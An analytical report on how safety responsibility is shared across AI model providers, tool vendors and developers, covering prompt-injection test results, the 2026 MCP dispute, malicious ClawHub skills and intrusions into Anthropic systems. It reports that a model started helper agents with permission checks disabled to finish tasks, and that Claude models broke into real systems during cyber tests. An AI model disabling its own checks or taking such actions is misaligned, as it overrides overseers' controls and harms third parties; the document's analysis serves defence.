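An extra safeguard may stop almost none of the remaining attacks or most of them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it tested the model as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone, 7.6% with the browser extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards stopped one in twenty of the attacks that succeeded against the model alone, and the improved ones stopped more than four in five.

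The improved safeguards stopped between 80% and 86% of the attacks that succeeded against each of three other Claude models. Independent safeguards would produce similar rates like these, since they would stop the same share of attacks whichever model they were used with. But the similar rates don't prove independence, because much the same attacks may have succeeded against all four models.

Anthropic published more detailed figures for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. In the coding and computer-use tests, the added safeguards were "probes", which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The browser test used the probes and a second safeguard that blocks dangerous actions. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the first three tests and 10 in the browser test.

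| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without added safeguards | With them | Scenarios broken at least once without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

In both coding tests, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but against the stronger attacker they fully protected only two more scenarios. A safeguard that stops most attempts may therefore do little against someone who can keep trying. Anthropic calls these conditions highly permissive, since the attacker trained on the test scenarios and real attackers rarely get 200 attempts without anyone noticing.

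The first row also shows that the risk is uneven. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, a 2.05% success rate over 200 attempts would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker broke only 18, so some scenarios must have been much easier to break than others. A developer whose product resembles one of the easier scenarios is at much greater risk than the average suggests.

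In the stronger coding test, the probes clearly did not fail independently of the models. They stopped 80% of the attacks that had beaten Opus 5, cutting the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21%. For Claude Sonnet 5, which was more resistant in this test, they stopped only 19%, and the rate fell from 19.47% to 15.76%. The attacks good enough to beat Sonnet 5 seem to have been mostly ones the probes also missed. Multiplying the two failure rates, as in the 1% calculation, would have made the combination look much safer than it was.

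A safeguard against one danger can increase another. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier for cybersecurity misuse, which hands suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, the older model handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these may have been easier cases. The classifier had apparently made attacks more likely to succeed. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, attacks succeeded about equally often against both models. None of the three rules allows for this kind of interference, because under all of them more effort by one firm can never make the system less safe.

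All the layers in these tests belonged to Anthropic, which could adjust them together and has said it is working on the interference between classifiers. A travel company that buys the model and adds another firm's filter would have more trouble detecting such interference. It would also have to supply its own equivalent of the probes in Anthropic's products if the provider did not include them.

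The browser result is the best evidence for a strong best-shot reading, on which one excellent defence would make the other firms' efforts unnecessary. The Decoder reported a similar result in July, when no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But a true success rate of about 2% could also produce zero successes in 129 trials. The attacks in the September browser test had also been developed against an older model. In the stronger coding test, nine in ten attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without probes. The Decoder notes that OpenAI shares the NCSC's doubt that a complete fix is possible. For now, a firm that relies entirely on the best safeguard is exposed if attackers find a weakness in it.

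### Cases between the three rules

Hirshleifer expected reality to be full of mixtures, such as the total of the best three shots or the average of the best and the worst. A formula that economists use for many kinds of production covers a whole range of them. For n firms with efforts x₁ to xₙ, the combined level of safety is

F = [(x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r) / n]^(1/r)

The number r measures how well one firm's effort can replace another's. At r = 1, F is the average effort, which is total effort divided by the number of firms. As r falls towards minus infinity, F approaches the lowest effort, and as r rises towards infinity, it approaches the highest. Economists call this the constant-elasticity form because, for r up to 1, the ease of substituting one firm's effort for another's does not change with how much effort each firm makes.

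The table applies the formula to three firms with efforts of 1, 2 and 4. The last column compares a little extra effort by the most careful firm with the same amount by the least careful one.

| r | Combined safety F | Value of extra effort by the most careful firm |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (weakest link) | 1 | None |
| −1 | 1.71 | One-sixteenth as much as the least careful firm's |
| 1 (total effort) | 2.33 | The same |
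| 2 | 2.65 | Four times as much |
| Infinity (best shot) | 4 | All of it, since the least careful firm's adds nothing |

At r = −1, the careful firm's work still improves safety, but a regulator or business partner would gain far more by getting the least careful firm to improve. Most weakest-link problems in AI systems probably look more like this than like the pure case. In the example of the three vendors with separate entrances, improving the best vendor helped a little, but much less than improving the worst.

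The formula's main limitation here is that it treats all firms alike, even though a provider's work affects thousands of products and a developer's work protects only the developer's own. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* handles such differences by giving each party's effort a separate weight for every other party. In one of its examples, a star-shaped network, the party at the centre protects everyone, while each outer party protects only itself and the centre.

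A provider with many developers looks much like that star. If everyone has the same costs and wants the same level of protection, there are two equilibria. Either the provider does all the safety work and the developers do none, or each developer does all of it for its own product and the provider does none. With a hundred developers, the second equilibrium costs a hundred times as much as the first but is just as stable.

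### When the attacker chooses the least protected firm

In the models discussed so far, a failure harms every firm in the system. In the *weakest-target* game, which Grossklags and colleagues introduced, the attacker harms only the firm with the least protection, so each firm needs only to be slightly better protected than another.

Suppose two rival travel companies face one attacker a year, who will cost the less protected company $100,000. If they are equally protected, the attacker hits both. Whichever company spends less would gain by spending slightly more than its rival. Once spending approaches $100,000, it is cheaper to spend nothing and accept the loss. The other company can then cut its own spending to almost nothing, and the two start outspending each other again, so no pair of fixed budgets is stable.

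In equilibrium, each company chooses its budget at random, with every amount from zero to $100,000 equally likely. Each spends $50,000 on average, and one of them still suffers the attack. The total cost averages $200,000, though the two could have kept it to about $100,000 by leaving one company exposed and sharing its loss. Grossklags and colleagues suggest using a decoy computer as the target, which would reduce the loss further. They find that the parties in this game almost always spend more on protection than is best for the group, whereas under the other three rules they tend to spend too little.

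In a second version of the game, good protection can defeat the attacker outright. If protection is cheap enough, all firms may protect themselves fully, and then nobody is harmed.

The weakest-target game suits rival applications when an attacker must work on each target separately, but not when the attacker plants instructions in bulk. Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every vulnerable agent that summarises it, so being better protected than a rival is no defence. The game also doesn't describe the firms behind a single product, because an attack on the payment firm also harms the travel company that relies on it.

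### How the developer partly chooses the game

Suppose the assistant whose tools all have full permissions has three tools, each with a 5% chance of being taken over in a given year. If any one of them can empty a traveller's account, the chance of that happening is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With ten such tools, it would be about 40%.

The travel company could restrict the search tool to returning text and send the map tool only the hotel's address. Then only the payment tool can take money directly, and the chance falls to 5%. If the company also gives that tool single-use card numbers that work only for the approved price, and these stop four out of five fraudulent charges, the chance falls to 1%. An intruder in the search tool can still plant instructions, but those instructions would have to get past the model's training, the company's filter and the spending limit. These changes turn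 most of a weakest-link problem into a layered one without any vendor becoming more careful.

The tests offer some support for this. *AutoDojo* grouped banking tasks by how much they left to the agent's judgement. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and no added defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open-ended tasks, 23.2% on the middle group and 13.9% on fully specified ones. The contrast between Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment and in a graphical interface is further support. In both cases, the model stayed the same while something a developer can influence changed.

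Restrictions make an agent less useful, and the developer bears most of that loss. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on two models, Llama and GPT-4o mini. The safest was CaMeL, a design that prevents untrusted text from deciding which actions an agent takes. It reduced attack success from 25% to 2.5% on Llama and from 45% to 5% on GPT-4o mini. But under attack, GPT-4o mini completed only 32.5% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 70% with no defence. With PromptArmor, a filter, it completed 75%, but the filter let through 12.5% of attacks. Filters can also make an agent much less useful. In the AutoDojo test, PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that DeepSeek's model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. A travel company that loses half its bookings to a security measure will switch it off, even if the provider and the travellers would prefer to keep it.

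Permissions are also only as reliable as whatever enforces them. While monitoring its own use of the new model, Anthropic found cases in which the model started helper agents with permission checks disabled. The model used these and similar workarounds to finish the user's task, and they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Still, a limit that the model can switch off is not a separate layer of protection. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* proposes enforcing the rules in ordinary software outside the model, where a planted instruction cannot override them.

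Some permissions have to stay broad for the product to work. A coding agent must be able to run code, and a payment tool must be able to charge cards. The travel company can limit how much a compromised payment tool takes from its own customers, but everyone still depends on the payment firm to secure any card details it stores.

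## What do security incidents with agent tools show?

Two security incidents of 2026 look like weakest-link failures. In one, criminals filled a marketplace for AI agents with malicious add-ons. In the other, intruders reached Anthropic's internal systems through its software suppliers. By contrast, the year's main dispute over MCP concerned a weakness that any of several firms could have dealt with, and several of them told the researchers who reported it that they were not responsible for doing so.

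### The MCP dispute of April 2026

An MCP tool can run on the vendor's servers or as a program on the application's own machine. In the second case, the official MCP software starts whatever program is listed in the application's settings. This is harmless if only the travel company's engineers can change the settings. But if the company let travellers add their own tools through its website, a hostile traveller could take over the company's server and read the data on it.

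OX Security, which sells security software, called this a critical flaw at the core of the protocol in its April 2026 report, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. Its researchers found the flaw in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. They first suspected LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, before tracing the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code.

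OX tested some of its claims and estimated others. Its researchers ran commands on six live services. Nine of the 11 tool marketplaces they tried accepted a malicious test submission without any review, according to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*. OX estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable but confirmed only 7,374 on the public internet, as flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* noted. OX also cited more than 150 million downloads, but one system can account for many of those. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, found the report worth reading but thought its headline suggested a broader technical finding than OX had made.

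OX had contacted Anthropic on 7 January. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how local tools work and "does represent a secure default". LangChain also called the behaviour expected, and said that application developers must check input from untrusted sources. The makers of FastMCP, another toolkit, said they were following the specification. ITPro reported that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local tools, and left developers responsible for securing the code.

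Anthropic also argued that this was not a valid vulnerability because a user had to approve the change to the settings. OX Security reports that most of the coding editors it examined required this approval, but that Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. OX is inconsistent about another editor, Cursor. It lists Cursor among the products that can be attacked this way, but also says Windsurf is the only one.

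### One upstream fix or many downstream ones

OX proposed that the official MCP software should start only programs that are on an approved list or declared in advance in a file called a manifest. This single change would protect every product that adopted the new version. Without it, thousands of developers would each have to find and fix the problem, and OX's researchers said that "Developers are not security engineers." OX's list of affected products partly supports this argument. Of ten products, three had a patch and one had a warning, while OX had reported the flaw to the other six without recording a fix.

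The case for Anthropic and LangChain is that the protocol cannot set one list of allowed programs that suits every application. A coding assistant may need to start almost any program, while a booking assistant may only ever need the same two. Penligent, a security vendor, points out that developers' tools have started other programs in this way for decades, and that the danger comes from products that let outsiders choose the program. On this view, a restriction in the official software would inconvenience many careful developers to protect a smaller number of careless ones.

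Cantina, another security company, describes the problem as architectural, but it also reports that guidance from MCP's maintainers had warned that a local tool could run any code on the user's machine. The guidance required applications with one-click installation to show the exact command and get the user's explicit approval. Cantina also describes a fix by a single developer, Cursor. Planted text could make Cursor's coding agent add a new tool and so run an attacker's code, so Cursor stopped the agent from changing its tool settings without approval.

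Which side could have prevented the harm more cheaply depends on how many legitimate uses an upstream restriction would disrupt. Suppose the restriction costs $200,000 to design and 5,000 developers must each spend $100 adapting their products, for a total of $700,000. If 200 exposed projects could each add their own check for $2,000, the downstream fixes would cost $400,000. If the restriction affected only 1,000 developers, it would cost $300,000 and be cheaper than the downstream fixes. These figures are invented, and neither side has published real ones. The comparison also assumes that all 200 projects would add the check. If only 60 did, the downstream fixes would cost $120,000 but leave 140 projects exposed.

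OX's two proposals also differ in how well they answer the objection that the people who write a protocol cannot know what to allow. An approved list written upstream answers it badly. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had such a list, and OX's researchers got around it. A manifest answers it better because each developer would decide in advance which programs the application may start, and the official software would only enforce that decision. That would suit a booking assistant with a fixed set of tools. But an editor whose users add new tools every week would need an exception, and its developer would still have to control who could use that exception. So the upstream fix seems to take less work for products with fixed tools, while the developer seems better placed to protect the others.

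Within a product of the first kind, either a restriction in the official software or a good check by the developer would be enough, so the problem is close to best shot. Across all products, it resembles the star-shaped network described earlier, with the official software at the centre. By April 2026, Anthropic also had less reason to invest in that software. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had already donated MCP and that OpenAI and Google had adopted it, so much of the benefit would have gone to Anthropic's competitors. The replies to OX fit the prediction that each firm would prefer another to act, but Anthropic and LangChain would have given the same replies if they simply believed the design was right.

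OX described systems exposed to attack, not actual thefts. Only the developers that wrote patches certainly spent time or money as a result. If an attack succeeded, the company running the exposed server and the people whose data it held would suffer the first losses.

Since then, the maintainers have changed how they handle security reports more than they have changed the software. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project's policy required maintainers who received a report about one official software kit to check the others for the same flaw, so that all the fixes could come out together. A security group in the project now screens new threats and is working on ways for an application to verify a tool's identity before using it. Another group is responsible for isolating local tools from the rest of the machine.

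The disputed default was still in place in July. According to the policy, the official software does not isolate local tools, and anyone who wants to run one with reduced privileges must enforce the limits themselves. The maintainers would still treat a flaw as a vulnerability if it was in code that an attacker could also reach over a remote connection. Late that month, OX Security still said that the root cause remained in the protocol.

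### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that many people use as a personal assistant. According to SC Media, users can extend it with "skills" from a marketplace called ClawHub. The author of a skill is therefore in effect a tool vendor. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign. Koi wrote its account in the voice of the AI assistant that helped with the audit, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

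The malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and other useful tools. A person who installed one could lose saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and private files. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen below 8%. Other researchers also found malicious skills, but did not confirm the exact share. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious.

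This is a clear weakest-link case because, as Unit 42 explains, a malicious skill gains control of everything the agent is allowed to do. Someone who picked five skills at random at the time of the first audit would have had a 47% chance of installing at least one that was malicious. Real users don't choose at random, and popular skills may well have been safer, but the risk still rises with each skill added.

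Varian's model also fits less well because it assumes that every party gains something from a working system, so a careless vendor might do more if the others paid it. The people who wrote these skills gained from the harm, so the only useful effort came from whoever could keep them out.

ClawHub could probably have checked skills with the least effort, since one check protects everyone who might install a skill. The 335 skills in the main campaign used nearly identical tactics, so an automated check that recognised one would probably have caught most of them. The other six were more varied, and two had harmful code hidden inside software that appeared to work. Koi, which sells automated checks, argues that people cannot review every skill by hand once a marketplace has more than 2,000.

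Koi, an outsider, found the skills and gave ClawHub a list of them to remove. OpenClaw's creator responded with a feature that let users report suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink. User reports can limit later damage, but somebody usually has to notice the harm first. The people who installed the skills bore the losses. Koi counted listings rather than installations, so its audit gives no estimate of the number of victims.

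Nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious submission in OX's test, which suggests that ClawHub was not unusually lax. A marketplace that accepts everything grows faster and spends less on review, while its users bear most of the harm.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours by exploiting flaws in other companies' business software. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said that the researchers had not reached its source code,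 users' conversations with Claude, or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The test was part of an Anthropic programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic, the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. The case is unusually informative because the same attacker tried two routes into the same company and only the one through the suppliers worked. More spending on Anthropic's own software would not have kept Cathedral out.

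But the pure weakest-link model predicts worse damage than Anthropic reported, because if the company had been only as safe as its weakest supplier, the intruders would have reached the model weights too. Anthropic evidently kept its most valuable assets separate from its sales and personnel software, much as the travel company can stop a search tool from accessing the traveller's card details. The case is only an analogy for the booking assistant, since these were programs that Anthropic's staff used rather than tools that Claude called for customers.

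Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that neither side has named the vendors or the flaws, so it is hard to say which firm could have prevented the intrusion most cheaply. An earlier repair by a vendor would have benefited all of its customers, whereas tighter limits at Anthropic would have protected only Anthropic. This is a reason to think the vendors were better placed to act. But Anthropic knew which of its systems held sensitive data and could decide what each outside program could reach.

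Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). He also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

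Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix, 凤凰网 reported. The known harm fell on Anthropic, on employees whose pay details Cathedral could see and on the business contacts in the exposed records. The vendors had to repair their products, but since nobody has named them, their other customers have no reason to leave or demand a discount. An unnamed vendor has less to lose from a failure, which lowers its benefit-cost ratio.

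The two companies still disagree about the severity. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and failed to disclose all of its activity, while Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum. Cathedral gains from an alarming result because it sells AI security tools to government and business, while Anthropic gains from a reassuring one.

### A test environment left open to the internet

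Another incident at Anthropic harmed three organisations that had no part in the arrangement. In July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been given a fictional scenario in which they were to break into another machine on the network and retrieve hidden information.

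This looks like a best-shot failure. Either company could have tested beforehand whether the environment could reach the internet. One such test would probably have been enough, and it would have taken less work than cleaning up afterwards. Each may have counted on the other to do it, although the brief public explanation does not establish this. The models also ran without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, which might have caught the problem.

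Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar case, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic reported that the earliest incidents dated from April, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three organisations had not detected the activity themselves. They could not have negotiated for better precautions, and a contract between Anthropic and its partner would have protected them only if it had been written to do so. The harm to them is an externality, like the uncompensated losses of travellers and hotels in the earlier example.

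### Why incidents cannot settle which model is right

OX, Koi and Cathedral all sell security products, and they looked where they expected to find problems. A firm that tests a product and finds nothing seldom publishes a report, so the public record contains more failures than a random sample of AI systems would. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor measure of how often such failures happen. But selective reporting doesn't make the findings wrong. Anthropic confirmed Cathedral's access, and other researchers found malicious skills on ClawHub.

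The record is also biased towards the weakest-link model, because attacks that a safeguard stops rarely become news. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts through tools with full permissions and 1,000 against products with three independent safeguards. If half of the first group and 1% of the second succeed, the first will produce 500 incidents and the second ten. The record would omit the 990 attacks that the layered products stopped, so someone who studied only the incidents would attribute 98% of the danger to weak suppliers, even though attackers had tried both routes equally often.

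Some successful attacks also go undetected. The two organisations that had not noticed Claude's intrusion would never have reported it, and Anthropic found it only by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Data theft is easy to miss because the owner still has the data afterwards.

Audits and planned tests avoid part of this problem. Koi examined every skill on ClawHub at the time, so its 12% is a share of a known total. OX reported the two marketplaces that rejected its submission as well as the nine that accepted it. Still, Koi may have missed well-hidden malicious skills or flagged some harmless ones. OX tested only eleven marketplaces, and a single submission to each shows little about how carefully it handles other submissions.

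A more serious limitation is that nobody measured effort, or the costs and stakes on which the models' predictions depend. The suppliers that let Cathedral in may have been careless, or they may have spent heavily and overlooked one flaw. In either case, the part that failed looks like the weakest link after a break-in. The missing measurements also affect any judgement about who could have prevented an incident most cheaply. The judgements made here about ClawHub and the testing partner rest on how many people one precaution would have protected, because the cost of that precaution is unknown.

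## Do model providers leave safety to the firms that build on them?

Incidents like these cannot show whether providers do less safety work because they expect developers to make up for it. Two formal models of AI supply chains give different answers. In one, a safety rule that applies only to application developers can lead the provider to cut its own safety work so much that the product becomes less safe than it would be without the rule. In the other, the provider may do too little safety work, but such a rule never makes the product less safe.

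### How a safety floor can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between a model provider and a developer that adapts the model for a particular use. The provider moves first and chooses how safe to make the model. The developer sees that level of safety and adds to it, and the two firms share the revenue. Before they start, a regulator may announce a *floor*, or minimum level of safety, for the provider's model, the developer's finished product, or both. Either firm can walk away, leaving both with nothing.

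The simplest version leaves out everything except safety. If the provider supplies x units and the developer adds y, the product's safety is x + y. Customers pay r for each unit of safety, and the provider receives a share δ of that revenue. Costs are quadratic, so each additional unit of effort costs more than the one before:

provider's profit = δ × r × (x + y) − c₀ × x²

developer's profit = (1 − δ) × r × (x + y) − c₁ × y²

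Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. One more unit of safety then brings the provider 0.5 and costs it 2x, so it stops at x = 0.25. The developer also adds 0.25, so total safety is 0.50. Each firm makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.40, which is less than the 0.50 the firms already achieve. The provider can now invest nothing and leave the developer to supply the whole 0.40. The developer will do so, because it still makes 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is better than walking away. The provider makes 0.20, up from 0.1875, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

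The provider earns half the floor if it does nothing, so it prefers doing nothing whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the developer therefore reduces safety to the level of the floor. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. With a floor above 0.50, the developer would lose money if it did all the work, so the provider does just enough to keep it in business.

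| Rule | Provider's effort | Developer's effort | Safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.40 on the developer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 1 on the developer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.50 on the provider | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.50 on the provider and 1 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

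Laufer's article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in Fast Company Middle East, compares this rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirement on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks, knowing that the restaurants must inspect the food. The rule does damage here for the same reason. Without a floor, the developer adds 0.25 whatever the provider does, so a provider that cuts its effort gets a less safe product and less revenue. With the floor, the developer is guaranteed to make up the shortfall.

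The range of harmful floors widens as the provider's share of revenue grows. If the provider gets 20%, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 reduce safety. If it gets 80%, the range starts at about 0.30.

A strong floor on the developer alone raises safety in this model but leaves the developer with no profit. A real developer would probably then demand a larger share of the revenue or drop the product. A floor on the provider alone never backfires, but floors on both firms can if the provider's is too low. With floors of 0.10 on the provider and 0.45 on the developer, the provider does the minimum and safety falls to 0.45. A floor of at least 0.25 on the provider prevents this, because the developer will always add another 0.25.

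### Why the firms cannot simply promise to do more

The last row of the table shows the best outcome for the two firms together. It doubles safety and raises each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25, but the firms don't reach it without the regulator.

Suppose the provider and developer agree informally that each will supply 0.50. The provider goes first and does so. The developer's payoff is then 0.25 if it also supplies 0.50, but 0.3125 if it supplies only 0.25, so it supplies 0.25. That leaves the provider with a payoff of 0.125, less than it would have had with no agreement. The provider can foresee this, so it supplies only 0.25 from the start, as it would with no agreement. Binding only the developer to supply 0.50 wouldn't work either, because the provider would then cut its own effort to 0.25 and get 0.3125.

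The two floors work because they bind both firms. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device and note that both firms would be willing to pay for it. This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, provided it also covers their partners.

The firms in the model can agree only on how to divide revenue, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of contract might work better. A contract that specified both firms' efforts, with penalties for falling short, could reproduce the last row of the table without a regulator. But each firm would have to check the other's work, which is rarely possible at present.

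Bargaining over the revenue split helps less. When Laufer and colleagues let the firms choose the split after learning of the floors, some floors still lowered safety under each of the three bargaining rules they simulated. In the simple example, choosing the split that maximises the firms' joint profit narrows the range of floors that lower safety from 0.375–0.50 to roughly 0.44–0.50. With a floor of 0.40, the firms would give the provider just under 40% of revenue, and it would no longer gain by withdrawing. With a floor of 0.49, they would give it about 88%. Each firm would then supply 0.245, and safety would be only slightly lower than with no rule.

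### How far the result extends

The full model adds performance, which also brings in revenue. Work on safety can make performance cheaper or more expensive to improve, or leave that cost unchanged. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, some safety floor on the developer alone would make the system less safe. If safety work made performance so expensive that the firms invested only in performance, safety would already be zero, so no floor could lower it.

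Well-chosen floors can benefit both firms, but higher floors may not increase their profits when safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, because the market already rewards firms for investing in both.

The basic example has one developer, but a provider sells the same model for many uses. Suppose there are ten identical markets, each with its own developer and the same figures as before. The provider now benefits from its safety work in all ten, so without regulation it supplies 2.5 units of effort and every product reaches a safety level of 2.75. If a regulator sets a floor in one market, the provider cuts its effort to 2.25 for any floor between 2.625 and 2.75. Safety then falls to the floor in the regulated market and to 2.5 in the other nine.

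The harmful range is now much narrower relative to the original level of safety, because a provider that neglects its model loses revenue in nine other markets. But a floor can now make the regulated product safer while making the others less safe, as a floor of 3 does by lowering the other nine to 2.5. With a hundred markets and a floor in one, safety in the others would fall by only about 1%. A rule for medical software alone would therefore probably not change a large provider's general safety work much, though the provider might still do less of the work that only medical products need.

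Fast Company Middle East describes a weak safety floor as one at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway. A regulator may have trouble telling whether its floor is weak, since it would have to know how safe products would be without the rule. The article also says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

### Competing developers and negotiated fees

Tsoy models one provider that serves several competing developers. The provider trains its model, and each developer then negotiates an access fee with it. After that, the developers do their own safety work and compete for customers. A developer's total level of safety is

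k + n^ρ

where k is the developer's own safety work and n is the provider's, counting the model's existing safety as the first unit. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training is less useful for any particular task than data the developer collects itself. But the provider's work helps all the developers at once.

This analysis differs from that of Laufer and colleagues in two assumptions: each unit of safety work costs the same as the last, and each reduces accidents by less than the last. A developer therefore has a fixed target for total safety, and if the provider does less, the developer makes up the whole difference.

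Suppose ten travel companies each want a total of 8, ρ is 0.5, and a unit of work costs the provider and the companies the same. If the provider supplies n units, each company saves √n units of its own work, so the ten together save 10√n. Suppose also that each company pays a fixed subscription, and that the provider has equal bargaining power and so collects half of that saving through its fees. The provider then chooses n to maximise 5√n − n, which gives 6.25. The provider and the companies together would gain most from maximising 10√n − n, which gives 25, four times as much work as the provider chooses to do.

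This happens because the companies negotiate after the provider has already spent the money. Together they would pay more for extra training, but each company's fee gives the provider only part of what that training saves the company. Charging by the amount of text processed makes the problem worse. If the companies' services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the provider's work drops from 6.25 to about 4.1.

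In this example, the provider's neglect wastes money but does not make the assistants less safe. With n = 6.25, the provider's work is worth 2.5 to each company, which adds 5.5 of its own. With n = 25, the provider's work would be worth 5, and each company would add 3. The total is 8 in both cases, but the group would spend 6.25 less in the second. The provider's incentives affect safety only when there are so many developers, or the developers' own targets are so low, that the provider does all the work.

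The developers have the opposite problem, investing more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. A travel company with a safer assistant has lower accident costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, but those gains come at the rivals' expense. With ten companies and the same degree of similarity between their services, the total of 8 is twice the level that would maximise the industry's profit, if the chance of accidents falls in proportion to total safety.

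That doesn't mean the assistants are too safe. The best total in this example is about 7.7 once customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful services are also counted, and even this figure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. More competition doesn't always bring more safety, because additional rivals reduce each company's sales and therefore how much it is willing to spend on safety.

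Tsoy finds that a floor on developers does not backfire. In the example, a floor of 7 has no effect, because the developers would bring the total back to 8 whatever the provider did. A floor of 10 would make the developers do more, and the provider would do no less than before. If the floor were too strict, the developers might stop using the model.

Requiring a minimum amount of safety work from the provider doesn't lower safety, though too strict a minimum could drive the provider out of the market. In this game, any minimum up to 25 units would raise the group's combined profit and leave safety at 8. In Laufer and colleagues' game, by contrast, a minimum for the provider alone raised safety but cut the provider's profit.

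Negotiated fees also limit the effect of a law that moves existing accident costs from the developers to the provider. According to Tsoy, the provider would charge higher fees, and both sides would invest as much in safety as before.

Tsoy considers only errors that become steadily rarer with more safety training, such as bad advice or toxic language, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The main results also assume that developers are alike, that none gains enough of an advantage from using the model to drive out the rest, and that regulators enforce floors perfectly. If developers find it hard to switch providers, adding rival providers would lower the fees without changing how much anyone invests. If switching were easy, price competition would leave providers with no profit from serving customers.

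### Why the two models disagree about floors

Tsoy attributes the backfiring effect to Laufer and colleagues' use of quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The assumptions about costs and benefits matter most when developers do some of the safety work themselves. A floor can backfire only if the developer, acting alone after the provider withdraws, would choose a lower level of safety than the two had reached before. In the first model, the developer would choose 0.25, and a floor of 0.40 forces it to do more. In the ten-company example, each company would return to 8 anyway, so a floor below 8 has no effect.

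Real developers probably fall in between, with costs that rise as Laufer and colleagues assume and benefits that shrink as Tsoy assumes. A developer would then make up part of what the provider left out, but a weak floor could still do some harm.

When the provider does all the safety work, constant costs no longer rule out backfiring, and the result depends on the fee. For example, suppose that in the earlier total-effort model, which also has constant costs, the developer still has a value of 6 and a cost of 1 per unit, while the provider has a value of 50 and the same cost. The provider has so much at stake that it supplies 3.9 units itself, although Varian showed that a first mover can sometimes free ride even without a rule. The system then fails 2% of the time, and the provider's payoff is 45.1.

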